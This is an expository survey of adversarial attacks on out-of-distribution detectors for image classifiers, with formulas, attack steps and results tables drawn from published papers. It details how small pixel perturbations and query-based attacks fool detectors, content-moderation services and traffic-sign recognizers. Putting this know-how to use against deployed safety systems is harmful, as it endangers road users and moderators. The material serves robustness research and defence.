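# Adversarial inputs that fool out-of-distribution detectors

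## Out-of-distribution detectors and how they can be attacked

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector runs beside a machine-learning model and flags inputs unlike the model's training data. Classifiers need a detector because they give every input one of their known labels. A network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of animals and vehicles has no label for "none of these", so it gives a picture of a house number a label such as "bird" or "truck", sometimes with high confidence. When the detector flags an input, the surrounding system can call in a person or move to a safe state. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) gives medical diagnosis and self-driving cars as example applications.

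Inputs like those the model was trained on are in-distribution. All other inputs are out-of-distribution, and each one is called an outlier. In experiments, researchers usually take the two kinds of input from two image collections whose classes do not overlap. The in-distribution data is often CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The outliers may come from SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, or from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes.

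Out-of-distribution detectors are vulnerable to adversarial examples. These are images that an optimization procedure has altered, too slightly for a person to notice, to change a neural network's output. Most work on adversarial examples concerns classifiers that mislabel the altered images. But detectors use the same sort of network, so the same procedure can make them accept an outlier or reject an ordinary image.

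This line of work began with *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), in which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved patterns that people could not recognize but that networks labelled as digits or familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. Some of the patterns also fooled a second network.

### Scores, thresholds and two measures

A detector gives each input $x$ a detection score $S(x)$, higher for inputs that look more in-distribution, and accepts the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The standard baseline comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, who read the score straight off the classifier. A classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ raw outputs $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$, the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

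$$p_k(x)=\frac{\exp f_k(x)}{\exp f_1(x)+\dots+\exp f_K(x)},\qquad S(x)=\max_k\,p_k(x).$$

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) detector uses this confidence as its score. It is post-hoc, meaning that it works on an already trained classifier without retraining.

The exponential makes this score sensitive to changes in the logits. With three classes and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the confidence is 84%; raising the first logit to 5 increases it to 98%. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%, so the score should not be read as a literal probability of being right. The baseline still works because real digits tend to score even higher, which means the score ranks inputs reasonably well.

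Where to put the threshold is a trade-off, since a strict one turns away normal inputs and a lenient one lets outliers through. The most common measure avoids the choice. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the chance that a random in-distribution input $x$ scores higher than a random outlier $z$:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P\big(S(x)>S(z)\big).$$

A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 90% for telling the digits from the noise and 95% for telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes.

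The other measure, FPR at 95% TPR (false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate), is the share of outliers that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. It can be poor even when AUROC is good. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports that the MSP detector for CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 91.6%, averaged over six collections of outliers, but accepted 51.7% of the outliers at this threshold.

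### Outlier exposure

A classifier that has only ever seen normal images has had no reason to be unsure about anything else. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, supplied the reason by adding a second term to the training loss. With $N$ labelled normal images $(x_i,y_i)$ and $M$ outliers $z_j$, training minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_{y_i}(x_i)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(z_j).$$

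The first part is the ordinary classification loss. The second part is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability on an outlier, which for ten classes means a confidence of 10%. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the image experiments. The outliers for CIFAR-10 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large set of small photographs scraped from the web. The researchers first removed every image that also appears in the CIFAR sets.

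The method works very well on unperturbed data. Ten further passes of training raised the MSP detector's average AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100, on test outliers not used in training. (The paper's false positive rate can't be compared with the one defined above, because it counts outliers as the positive class and so measures false alarms on normal images.) A classifier of house numbers trained with natural photographs as outliers could also detect emojis. But when Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as the training outliers instead, the network quickly memorized the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before.

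This loss has no term for the points near a training outlier. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the gap with a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. An ordinary classifier is overconfident on it, while one trained with outlier exposure gives it low confidence. They then searched the images that differ from the photograph by at most 0.01 in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found one on which the second classifier is overconfident too, though the change is hardly visible. One remedy, adversarial outlier exposure, is to train on the nearby image with the highest loss instead of the outlier itself.

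### What an attacker wants, may change and knows

A claim that a detector is robust means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goal and capabilities. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car in which a detector screens images before they reach a traffic-sign classifier. The detector gives higher scores to inputs that look more familiar. In an outlier attack, someone slightly alters a mailbox to raise its score, so the detector accepts it. The classifier, which must choose some sign, labels it a stop sign, and the car stops. In an inlier attack, a small change to a real stop sign lowers its score, so the detector rejects it as unfamiliar and the car doesn't stop.

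An attacker can also raise the scores of outliers and lower those of normal images at the same time. This is much harder to withstand because the gap between the two groups closes from both ends. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, point out that it effectively doubles the attacker's budget. They tested this on a vision transformer, a large modern type of image network, with CIFAR-10 as normal data and the MSP score. AUROC was 97.5% without an attack, 44.8% when only the normal images were attacked, 17.2% when only the outliers were attacked, and 0.2% when both were.

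Some attacks start from noise instead of a photograph. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, made noise images by scrambling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then smoothing the result. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier separated this noise from real images with an AUROC of 82.7%. After an attack, its average confidence on the noise was 100.0% and its AUROC was 3.5%, although the altered noise still looked nothing like an animal or a vehicle. They also trained a classifier to give uniform probabilities on such noise, a method similar to outlier exposure. Its AUROC was 100% on fresh noise but fell to 3.2% under attack, no better than that of the classifier without the extra training.

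Starting from noise can also make it easier to attack a classifier that has gone through adversarial training, a defence in which the network learns from attacked versions of its own training images. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) attacked such a classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Their attack reached its target class 22.9% of the time when it started from normal images and 87.9% of the time when it started from Gaussian noise. Robustness around normal images evidently did not extend to parts of the input space that the adversarial training had not covered.

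The limit on the change is usually a norm and a radius. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a radius of $\epsilon$ lets every value change by up to $\epsilon$ at once. The $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so it allows a large change to a few pixels or a small one to many. All inputs within the radius form the perturbation ball. Pixel values normally have 256 levels, so an $L_\infty$ radius of 1/255 is one level, 0.01 is about two and a half, and 8/255 is eight. The noise experiment by Hein and colleagues used 0.3, about 76 levels, which would visibly damage a photograph.

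Sehwag and colleagues give two reasons to limit how much an attacker can change an outlier, even though it has no true label to preserve. First, the attacker may need to keep the content intact. A custom roadside sign must still look like that sign, and a harmless picture that someone wants a content filter to block must stay harmless. Second, the limit helps measure how densely inputs that fool the detector fill the space, since finding one close to nearly every starting point is worse than finding one somewhere. When the outlier is noise, there is no content to keep, so an attacker could reasonably drop the limit and succeed more often.

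Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and knows the defence. Defences are usually judged in this setting, because one that works only while its design is secret may fail once the design leaks. An attacker with only query access can submit inputs and read the output probabilities, and must use many queries to estimate how to change the pixels. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a commercial content-moderation service in this way. A transfer attack needs even less access, since the attacker builds the altered image against a different model and hopes that it works on the target. Transfer attacks are a weak test of a detector. One that Azizmalayeri and colleagues had trained to withstand attacks kept an AUROC of at least 86.5% against images built on seven other models, but dropped to 69.3% when they attacked it directly,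 altering both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images.

An attack can also wrongly target the classifier instead of the detector. The two are different functions, even when they share a network, so an image that fools one may not fool the other. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *Out-of-Distribution Data*, that an attack on the detector follows the gradient of the detection score, while an attack on the classifier follows the gradient of the classification loss. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested how much this matters on OSAD, a defence whose designers had evaluated it by attacking the classifier. That kind of attack left OSAD's AUROC at 81.3%, while an attack on the detection score, starting from the same normal images, reduced it to 54.4%, close to guessing.

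An attack on the classifier pushes a normal image towards a wrong class and may well leave the confidence high, whereas an attacker who wants the detector to reject the image has to lower the confidence. When Chen and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images to fool the classifier, the detector with outlier exposure rejected only 12.2% of them, at a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, therefore has to target the score the detector uses.

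### Projected gradient descent on a detection score

Take an outlier $z$ with $d$ pixel values; a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. The attacker wants the highest score in the perturbation ball:

$$\max_{z'}\;S(z')\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|z'-z\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\quad z'\in[0,1]^d.$$

For an inlier attack the maximum becomes a minimum. Solving this exactly is infeasible for networks of realistic size, so attacks search for a good answer. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

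$$z_{t+1}=\Pi\big(z_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla S(z_t))\big).$$

It goes as follows.

1. Start from $z$ itself or from a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient $\nabla S$, which gives for each pixel value the rate at which the score rises as that value rises.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the score.
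4. Apply the projection $\Pi$, which moves any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1, back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat for a set number of steps and keep the best image.

With a radius of 0.01 and a step of 0.004, a pixel value of 0.500 might go to 0.504, then 0.508, then 0.512, which the projection reduces to 0.510. The score can change a lot even though each pixel changes little, because thousands of small contributions add up. To a first approximation, a single step to the edge of the ball raises the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of all $d$ gradient entries.

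In practice, attackers often replace $S$ with a smoother quantity that changes with it. For an outlier, Chen and colleagues lower the entropy of the class probabilities, which concentrates them on a few classes and raises the confidence. For a normal image, they push the probabilities towards uniform. Their attack takes ten steps. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, use more thorough attacks, with up to 500 steps, several kinds of starting point, and a separate random search with 5,000 queries. The random search uses no gradients, because a detector can be so flat around outliers that the gradient is exactly zero and plain PGD never leaves its starting point. All of their attacks optimize the final detection score directly.

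Against detectors with no defence even the short attack is plenty. These are AUROC figures in percent:

| Detector | Normal data | Inputs under attack | Radius | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | CIFAR-10 | both | 1/255 | 91.6 | 10.3 | Chen and colleagues |
| Outlier exposure | CIFAR-10 | both | 1/255 | 98.5 | 25.1 | Chen and colleagues |
| Outlier exposure | German traffic signs | both | 1/255 | 99.9 | 96.1 | Chen and colleagues |
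| Outlier exposure | nine types of animals | outliers (aircraft) | 0.01 | 99.7 | 0.4 | Meinke and colleagues |

The rows differ in network, outliers and strength of attack, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. They do show that outlier exposure works well on clean data but gives little protection against attacks. On CIFAR-10, its FPR at 95% TPR rose from 4.47% to 99.99% when each pixel value could change by one level in 255. The traffic signs are a partial exception, since AUROC barely changed but the share of accepted outliers rose from 0.02% to 25.85%.

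### From an attack to a worst case

An attack gives only a lower bound on how badly a detector can fail. If PGD raises an outlier's score to 0.80, another point in the ball may still reach 0.85, and running more steps cannot rule that out. Ruling it out requires a certificate, which is a mathematical upper bound on the score that holds for every input in the ball. Computing one requires propagating the whole ball through the network instead of testing single points.

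Meinke and colleagues define a worst-case AUROC that both kinds of evidence can approach. It is the ordinary AUROC with each outlier's score replaced by the highest score in its own ball:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{worst}}=P\Big(S(x)>\max_{\|z'-z\|_\infty\le\epsilon}S(z')\Big).$$

The attacker must keep each outlier close to its original image. If the attacker could instead pick the worst outlier from a collection, one image that happened to fool the detector would bring the measure close to zero. This would happen for almost any detector, so the measure would not help compare them.

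Suppose three in-distribution images have confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and three outliers have 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. The in-distribution image has the higher confidence in all nine possible pairs of an in-distribution image and an outlier, so AUROC is 100%.

An attack then raises the outliers' scores to 0.99, 0.92 and 0.80. The image at 0.95 still scores higher than two of them, the image at 0.90 scores higher than one, and the image at 0.70 scores higher than none. AUROC falls to 3/9, or 33%. This adversarial AUROC is an upper limit on the true worst-case AUROC, because a stronger attack could only lower it.

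Suppose certificates prove that the three outliers can never score above 0.99, 0.97 and 0.85, whatever the attack. At these limits, only two of the nine pairs are ranked correctly, because only the images at 0.95 and 0.90 score above an outlier, and only above the third. The guaranteed AUROC is therefore 2/9, or 22%, and the true worst case lies between 22% and 33%. That interval could be due to a weak attack or a loose proof, and we cannot determine which from these numbers.

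If a detector has no certificates, the only proven upper limit on its confidence is 1. No normal image can exceed that limit, so the guaranteed AUROC is 0%. This figure means that no better performance has been proved, whereas an AUROC of 0% under attack would be a demonstrated failure.

The same six images give a worse result under FPR at 95% TPR. With only three normal images, a threshold that accepts 95% of them has to accept all three, so it sits just below 0.70. The attack raises the number of outliers that pass from zero to all three. The proven limits are all above 0.70, so they can't guarantee that any outlier is rejected. Real detectors behave much the same way. Meinke and colleagues report useful guarantees for AUROC but none for the false positive rate with any method they examined, including their own.

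### Which inputs need protecting

Researchers disagree about whether attacks on normal images should count. Meinke and colleagues defend only against attacks on outliers. They argue that an outlier by definition has nothing to do with the task, so no imperceptible change should turn it into a normal input. A perturbed normal image is less clear-cut. If the change resembles camera noise, the image is still in-distribution, but a change that no camera would produce may make the image highly atypical, and a detector is then arguably right to flag it. They add that training for robustness around normal images lowers accuracy on clean ones, which discourages people from using such methods.

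Azizmalayeri and colleagues reject this. A change of up to 8/255 does not alter what an image shows, so in their view the detector should keep giving the same answer, whether the image is normal or an outlier. They criticize earlier work for leaving normal images unperturbed, or for using very small radii, to protect accuracy. Chen and colleagues agree and build this position into their error measure, which averages the share of normal images that a permitted change can make the detector reject and the share of outliers that a permitted change can make it accept. The survey by Karunanayake and colleagues also defines robust detection to cover both normal images and outliers.

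Whether a detector should reject an adversarial image depends largely on what "in-distribution" means. If it refers to what the image shows, a stop sign with adversarial noise is still a stop sign, and rejecting it is an error. If it refers to how probable the exact pixels are, the noise makes the image unusual. Experiments can't settle which definition is right. The consequences of a rejection are easier to reason about, and they depend on the system. A radiologist who has to check a rejected scan loses some time, while a car that ignores a rejected stop sign may hit someone.

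Another argument for the one-sided position depends less on definitions. Most classifiers are easy to fool with small changes to normal images. Making the detector accept every slightly altered stop sign is of little use if the classifier then labels it a speed limit sign, since rejecting the image would have been better. Two-sided robustness therefore seems worth pursuing mainly where the classifier is robust too. Meinke and colleagues suggest combining their detector with a robustly trained classifier where an application needs it.

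Defending only against attacks on outliers leaves a detector vulnerable to attacks on normal images. ATOM, one such defence, has an AUROC of 98.3% on clean data with CIFAR-10 as the normal set. Its AUROC fell to 15.6% when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the normal images at a radius of 8/255.

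## Small perturbations against detectors added to trained classifiers

The MSP score uses only the classifier's largest probability. Later post-hoc detectors use more information from the same trained network, such as its gradients or internal features. They often separate outliers from normal data better on clean images, but small perturbations still defeat them.

### ODIN, and how to differentiate through it

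Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, proposed ODIN, which modifies the MSP score in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, and it shifts the image slightly in the direction that raises the score:

$$S_T(x)=\max_k\frac{\exp(f_k(x)/T)}{\sum_j\exp(f_j(x)/T)},\qquad \tilde x=x+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla\log S_T(x)\big),\qquad S_{\mathrm{ODIN}}(x)=S_T(\tilde x).$$

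The detector runs the image through the network, computes a gradient, shifts every pixel value by $\eta$, and runs the shifted image through the network. Common settings for CIFAR-10 are $T=1000$ and $\eta=0.0014$, which is about a third of one pixel level.

At such a high temperature all class probabilities are close to $1/K$. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 84% at $T=1$ but a score of 0.33389 at $T=1000$. Raising the first logit to 5 moves that score only to 0.33433. The tiny range doesn't matter, since a detector needs only the ranking, and for large $T$ the ranking follows a simple quantity:

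$$S_T(x)\approx\frac1K+\frac{1}{K^2T}\sum_k\big(f_{\max}(x)-f_k(x)\big).$$

At a high temperature, the score is essentially the total gap between the largest logit and the others. At lower temperatures, it also drops when the gaps are uneven, as they tend to be for normal images. A picture of a dog, for example, gives "cat" a fairly high logit and "truck" a low one.

The input shift helps separate normal images from outliers with the same score. To a first approximation, it raises $\log S_T$ by $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which Liang and colleagues found tends to be larger for normal images. ODIN therefore relies on the same sensitivity to small input changes that attacks exploit. It works well on clean data. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and outliers cropped from TinyImageNet, a collection of object photographs, FPR at 95% TPR dropped from 34.7% to 4.3%. In a harder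 test, with CIFAR-100 and shrunken images, it dropped from 82.2% to 44.3%.

An attacker who knows the design can get around both changes with little difficulty. The temperature makes the gradient tiny, but PGD uses only its sign. The input shift contains a sign function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so a small change to the original image almost always changes the shifted image by the same amount. The attacker can therefore shift the image as ODIN does, compute the gradient of $S_T$ there, and use it to update the unshifted image. This roughly doubles the computation per step.

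### Distances in feature space

The Mahalanobis score, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, ignores the class probabilities and uses the network's features instead, usually the vector $z$ that enters the last layer. From the training images one computes the mean feature vector $\mu_k$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. The score is the negative distance to the nearest class:

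$$\mathrm{MD}_k(z)=(z-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k),\qquad S_{\mathrm{Maha}}(x)=-\min_k\mathrm{MD}_k(z).$$

The inverse covariance measures each deviation against the normal spread in its direction. A deviation of 0.4 adds 0.04 to the distance where the training features have a variance of 4, and adds 4 where their variance is 0.04. The full version of the detector also shifts the input as ODIN does, computes distances at several layers, and combines them with a logistic regression. (Lee and colleagues also used it to catch adversarial examples.)

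Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, count the Mahalanobis score among the most effective post-hoc methods on clean data from ImageNet, the standard large photograph collection. They improve the score by scaling every feature vector to length one, but an attacker can still compute gradients through that scaling.

Outliers that resemble the normal data cause more trouble. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, examined a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 images as outliers. In the 120 feature directions with the largest variance, outliers lay clearly farther from the class means than normal images did. In the remaining directions the two groups looked alike, yet those directions contributed so much to the total that they swamped the useful part. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance $\mathrm{MD}_0$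 to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features without regard to class:

$$S_{\mathrm{rel}}(x)=-\min_k\big(\mathrm{MD}_k(z)-\mathrm{MD}_0(z)\big).$$

The two distances nearly cancel in directions where the classes don't differ. Subtracting one from the other amounts to taking a likelihood ratio, which compares how well one class explains the features with how well the training data as a whole does. AUROC rose from 75.0% to 81.1%.

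Attacking either score takes one more application of the chain rule. If $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, then

$$\nabla_x\mathrm{MD}_k=2\,J(x)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k),$$

and for the relative score the attacker subtracts the same expression for $\mathrm{MD}_0$. Standard software computes the product with $J$ automatically. At each step the attacker uses whichever class is nearest at that moment. Because of $\Sigma^{-1}$, small feature movements in low-variance directions can change the plain score a great deal. The relative score cancels much of that effect where the direction carries no class information, which is some reason to expect it to be harder to attack.

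### Attacks that aim only at a class label

Sehwag and colleagues ran an early, broad test of perturbed outliers. They used eleven networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and five sources of outliers for each training set. For the detector tests, they used CIFAR-10 classifiers and set the detection threshold to accept 95% of normal images. They then ran PGD for 100 steps to push each outlier towards a randomly chosen class, keeping the perturbation within a radius of 8/255 or 16/255.

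Besides ODIN they attacked a "confidence-calibrated" classifier, which learns to give uniform probabilities on synthetic outliers near the class boundaries. These are the percentages of perturbed outliers that each detector accepted:

| Source of outliers | ODIN, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Calibrated, 8/255 | Calibrated, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8 | 97.4 | 46.4 | 47.5 |
| VOC12 (photographs of objects) | 74.4 | 97.4 | 47.1 | 47.2 |
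| Internet photographs | 81.6 | 98.7 | 42.5 | 45.4 |
| MNIST digits | 72.6 | 99.8 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 0 | 4.2 | 20.9 | 21.9 |

Without an attack, ODIN caught more than 78% of the outliers of each kind. Under attack at the larger perturbation radius, it missed 97.4% of the outliers made from ImageNet images.

The attack never used ODIN's score, but it succeeded because an image pushed firmly into one class has a large gap between its top logit and the rest, which ODIN measures. A well-run attack on the score should do at least as well, so these percentages probably understate the problem. The low figures for noise did not hold when Sehwag and colleagues replaced the DenseNet in the table with a Wide ResNet, another common convolutional design. Nearly all of the perturbed noise then passed.

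The calibrated classifier is probably no more robust, even though its miss rate stayed below 100% when the attack could change the image by any amount. Such an attack could replace the outlier with an ordinary CIFAR-10 image, which the detector accepts 95% of the time, so the search evidently failed to find solutions that exist. Sehwag and colleagues suspected that the model's gradients were uninformative.

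They also attacked two more realistic systems. One was Clarifai's content-moderation service, which sorts pictures into "safe", "suggestive", "explicit", "gore" and "drugs". The researchers took 30 images of digits, clothes and noise that the service had labelled safe and got it to move them into the other four classes. This took 3,000 queries on average, and the mean confidence was 0.7. Someone could use such images to flood human moderators with false alarms.

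The other target was a traffic-sign recognizer with 98.5% accuracy on its test data. The researchers optimized altered logos and custom signs under random changes of lighting, angle and size, then printed them. The recognizer assigned the custom signs to the intended class 95.2% of the time, but for these signs the attack could change the pixels inside a mask by any amount. Both experiments measured class labels and confidence, and neither tested a separate OOD detector. They show that such attacks can work without access to gradients and can remain effective after printing.

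### Attacks on both sides of the threshold

Chen and colleagues aimed at the detector's decision and altered normal images as well as outliers. For MSP and ODIN they used the attack on the class probabilities described earlier. For the Mahalanobis detector the attack works on the output $p$ of the logistic regression, the estimated probability that an image is normal. It raises $-\log p$ for a normal image and $-\log(1-p)$ for an outlier. Ten steps gave these AUROC figures in percent, averaged over six collections of outliers:

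| Score | Normal data | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | CIFAR-10 | 91.6 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| ODIN | CIFAR-10 | 93.9 | 28.5 | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 88.5 | 32.5 | 5.9 | 1.1 |
| MSP | German traffic signs | 98.5 | 73.3 | 26.1 | 6.4 |
| ODIN | German traffic signs | 98.8 | 75.4 | 27.4 | 6.5 |
| Mahalanobis | German traffic signs | 98.3 | 70.5 | 26.4 | 7.8 |

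On CIFAR-10, changing pixels by one level (1/255) was enough to make most outliers score above most normal images. The same effect took a change of two levels against the traffic-sign detectors. At one level their AUROC was still over 70%, but the Mahalanobis detector already accepted every outlier at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal signs.

ODIN and Mahalanobis seem to hold up better than MSP on CIFAR-10 at the smallest radius. This is weak evidence that their scores are more robust, because the attacks left out the input shift that both detectors apply before scoring. The difference almost disappeared at 4/255. Combining ODIN with outlier exposure did not help much, and AUROC still fell from 98.6% to 34.3% at 1/255. Chen and colleagues responded with ALOE, a defence that trains on perturbed in-distribution and outlier images.

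### Large pretrained models

The networks in these tests were fairly small. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) tested whether better features make a detector harder to fool, using a large vision transformer pretrained on a huge collection of photographs and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. With the Mahalanobis score, the model distinguished CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 98.0%, slightly above the human benchmark of about 96%.

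The attack took 30 signed gradient steps on the detection score of each of 128 outliers and did not change the normal images. The table shows AUROC in percent before the attack and after it, at a radius of 1/255.

| Score | Outliers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | CIFAR-10 | 94.3 | 27.5 |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 41.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 97.1 | 71.8 |
| Mahalanobis | SVHN | 99.4 | 34.5 |
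| Relative Mahalanobis | SVHN | 97.2 | 43.2 |
| Mahalanobis, two networks | CIFAR-10 | 97.9 | 68.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, two networks | CIFAR-10 | 97.7 | 78.6 |

With the plain Mahalanobis score, detection was worse than guessing after a change of one pixel level. On CIFAR-10, the relative score lost 25 points and the plain score lost 57, although the two were about equally good on clean images. One would expect this if the subtraction removes directions that an attacker could otherwise use, but Fort did not test that mechanism. On the house numbers of SVHN, the relative score's lead shrank to nine points. Fort also used a single, arbitrarily chosen step size, so a stronger attack might narrow the gap further.

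Averaging the scores of two networks in an ensemble also helped, even when the attack targeted the average. With the plain score, the two networks had AUROCs of 56.1% and 54.9% under attack separately, and 68.7% together. Combining the ensemble with the relative score gave the best result, but AUROC still fell by 19 points at the smallest radius worth testing.

These results depend heavily on image size. CIFAR images have 3,072 pixel values, but the transformer needs larger inputs, so the images were upscaled to 442,368 values, each of which the attack could alter separately. Fort repeated the test on 32 outliers, allowing changes only in the original small image. AUROC at 1/255 was then 93.1% with the plain score and 90.1% with the relative one, so it no longer collapsed, and the relative score no longer did better than the plain one. Under this restriction, all the values that upscaling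 derives from one pixel change together, and many of their effects on the score probably cancel.

Which test is fair depends on the system. An attacker who can only submit a small image doesn't control the upscaled pixels, but one facing a detector that accepts large photographs can change every pixel. Low resolution alone doesn't protect a detector, because Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detectors collapsed under perturbations of 1/255 on images of the original size, although the attack perturbed both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images.

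### CLIP and other foundation models

Many newer detectors use foundation models, general-purpose networks that organizations download and use without retraining. The best-known example for images is CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million captioned pictures so that an image and its description get similar feature vectors. A user can then classify an image by comparing its vector with those of written class names.

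Fort used this to build a detector from class names alone. Its score is the image's similarity to the best-matching CIFAR-100 class name minus its similarity to the best-matching CIFAR-10 class name. AUROC was 94.7% on clean images and below 10% under perturbations of 1/255, the worst result of any method in the study.

A more worrying attack needs no knowledge of the detector. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, simply moved an image's features $h(x)$ as far as possible from where they started:

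$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \cos\big(h(x+\delta),\,h(x)\big).$$

The attack was tested on maximum concept matching (MCM), which applies the softmax to an image's similarities to the class names and takes the largest value. The task was to recognize pet breeds, and the threshold accepted 95% of clean photographs. At a radius of 16/255, the detector rejected 98.7% of the altered pet photographs when the attacker had the same CLIP model. Other CLIP models rejected an average of 89.8% of the images built on that model. With a hundred ImageNet classes, this average was 54.5%. Random noise of the same strength had very little effect.

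Pet photographs altered using two CLIP models also fooled detectors built on DINOv2, which learns from images without text, and SWAG, which learns from weakly labelled images. With a simple linear classifier on top, the DINOv2 detector rejected 79.2% of the altered photographs and the SWAG detector rejected 91.5%.

Inkawhich and colleagues started from random noise and moved its features towards the text features of one class name, so that detectors would accept it as in-distribution. A detector built on the same CLIP model accepted all of these images. A detector built on a different CLIP model accepted 69.4% in the pet task and 82.6% in a task with twenty ImageNet classes. The second detector's AUROC was still 79.6% and 71.6%, respectively, because the noise images cleared the threshold but scored lower than most real photographs.

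Transfer matters more here than for privately trained classifiers because an attacker can often guess which public model a system uses. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026), which studies defences for CLIP, assumes that the model's weights are public and only the defence is private.

Detectors for CLIP have since moved on from MCM. NegLabel, which *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes as widely used, compares the image's features $h$ with $C$ class names $e_i$ and with $M$ "negative" names $e_j^-$ chosen to be unlike them:

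$$S_{\mathrm{NegLabel}}(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{C}e^{\cos(h,e_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{C}e^{\cos(h,e_i)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{\cos(h,e_j^-)/\tau}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is a temperature. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers AdaNeg, a later variant that adapts the negative references during use, based on images that look like outliers. The NegLabel formula is smooth in $h$, so an attacker who has CLIP's weights and the list of names can differentiate it directly. Pulling an outlier's features towards one class name, as in the attack on MCM, should raise the NegLabel score as well.

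Tests with ordinary image corruptions don't show how such detectors would perform under attack. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) reports that a CLIP detector holds up fairly well under noise and blur. The MCM detector also withstood random noise, but it failed under an optimized change of the same size. Standard benchmarks such as OpenOOD cover natural shifts and corruptions but omit attacks, according to *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024).

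### Why the scores collapse

The simplest explanation is that a post-hoc score is computed from the network's features, so if tiny pixel changes can move those features a long way, the score will move too. The attack by Inkawhich and colleagues is direct evidence for this, because it targets only the features and still defeats detectors with several kinds of classifier on top. In their plots of CLIP's feature space, altered normal images mixed with clean ones at a perturbation size of 4/255 but formed a separate cluster at 8/255, close to the natural outliers.

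A result from Chen and colleagues also supports this explanation. They adversarially trained a classifier on normal images only, which makes the network less sensitive. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of 1/255 was 66.7%, compared with 10.3% for an ordinary classifier with the MSP score. It still accepted 98.4% of the outliers at the usual threshold, so making the classifier less sensitive is only part of a remedy. The form of the score also matters, since the plain and relative Mahalanobis scores performed very differently on the same transformer.

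Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that a classifier learns whatever separates its own classes and isn't trained to learn what would mark an input as new. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

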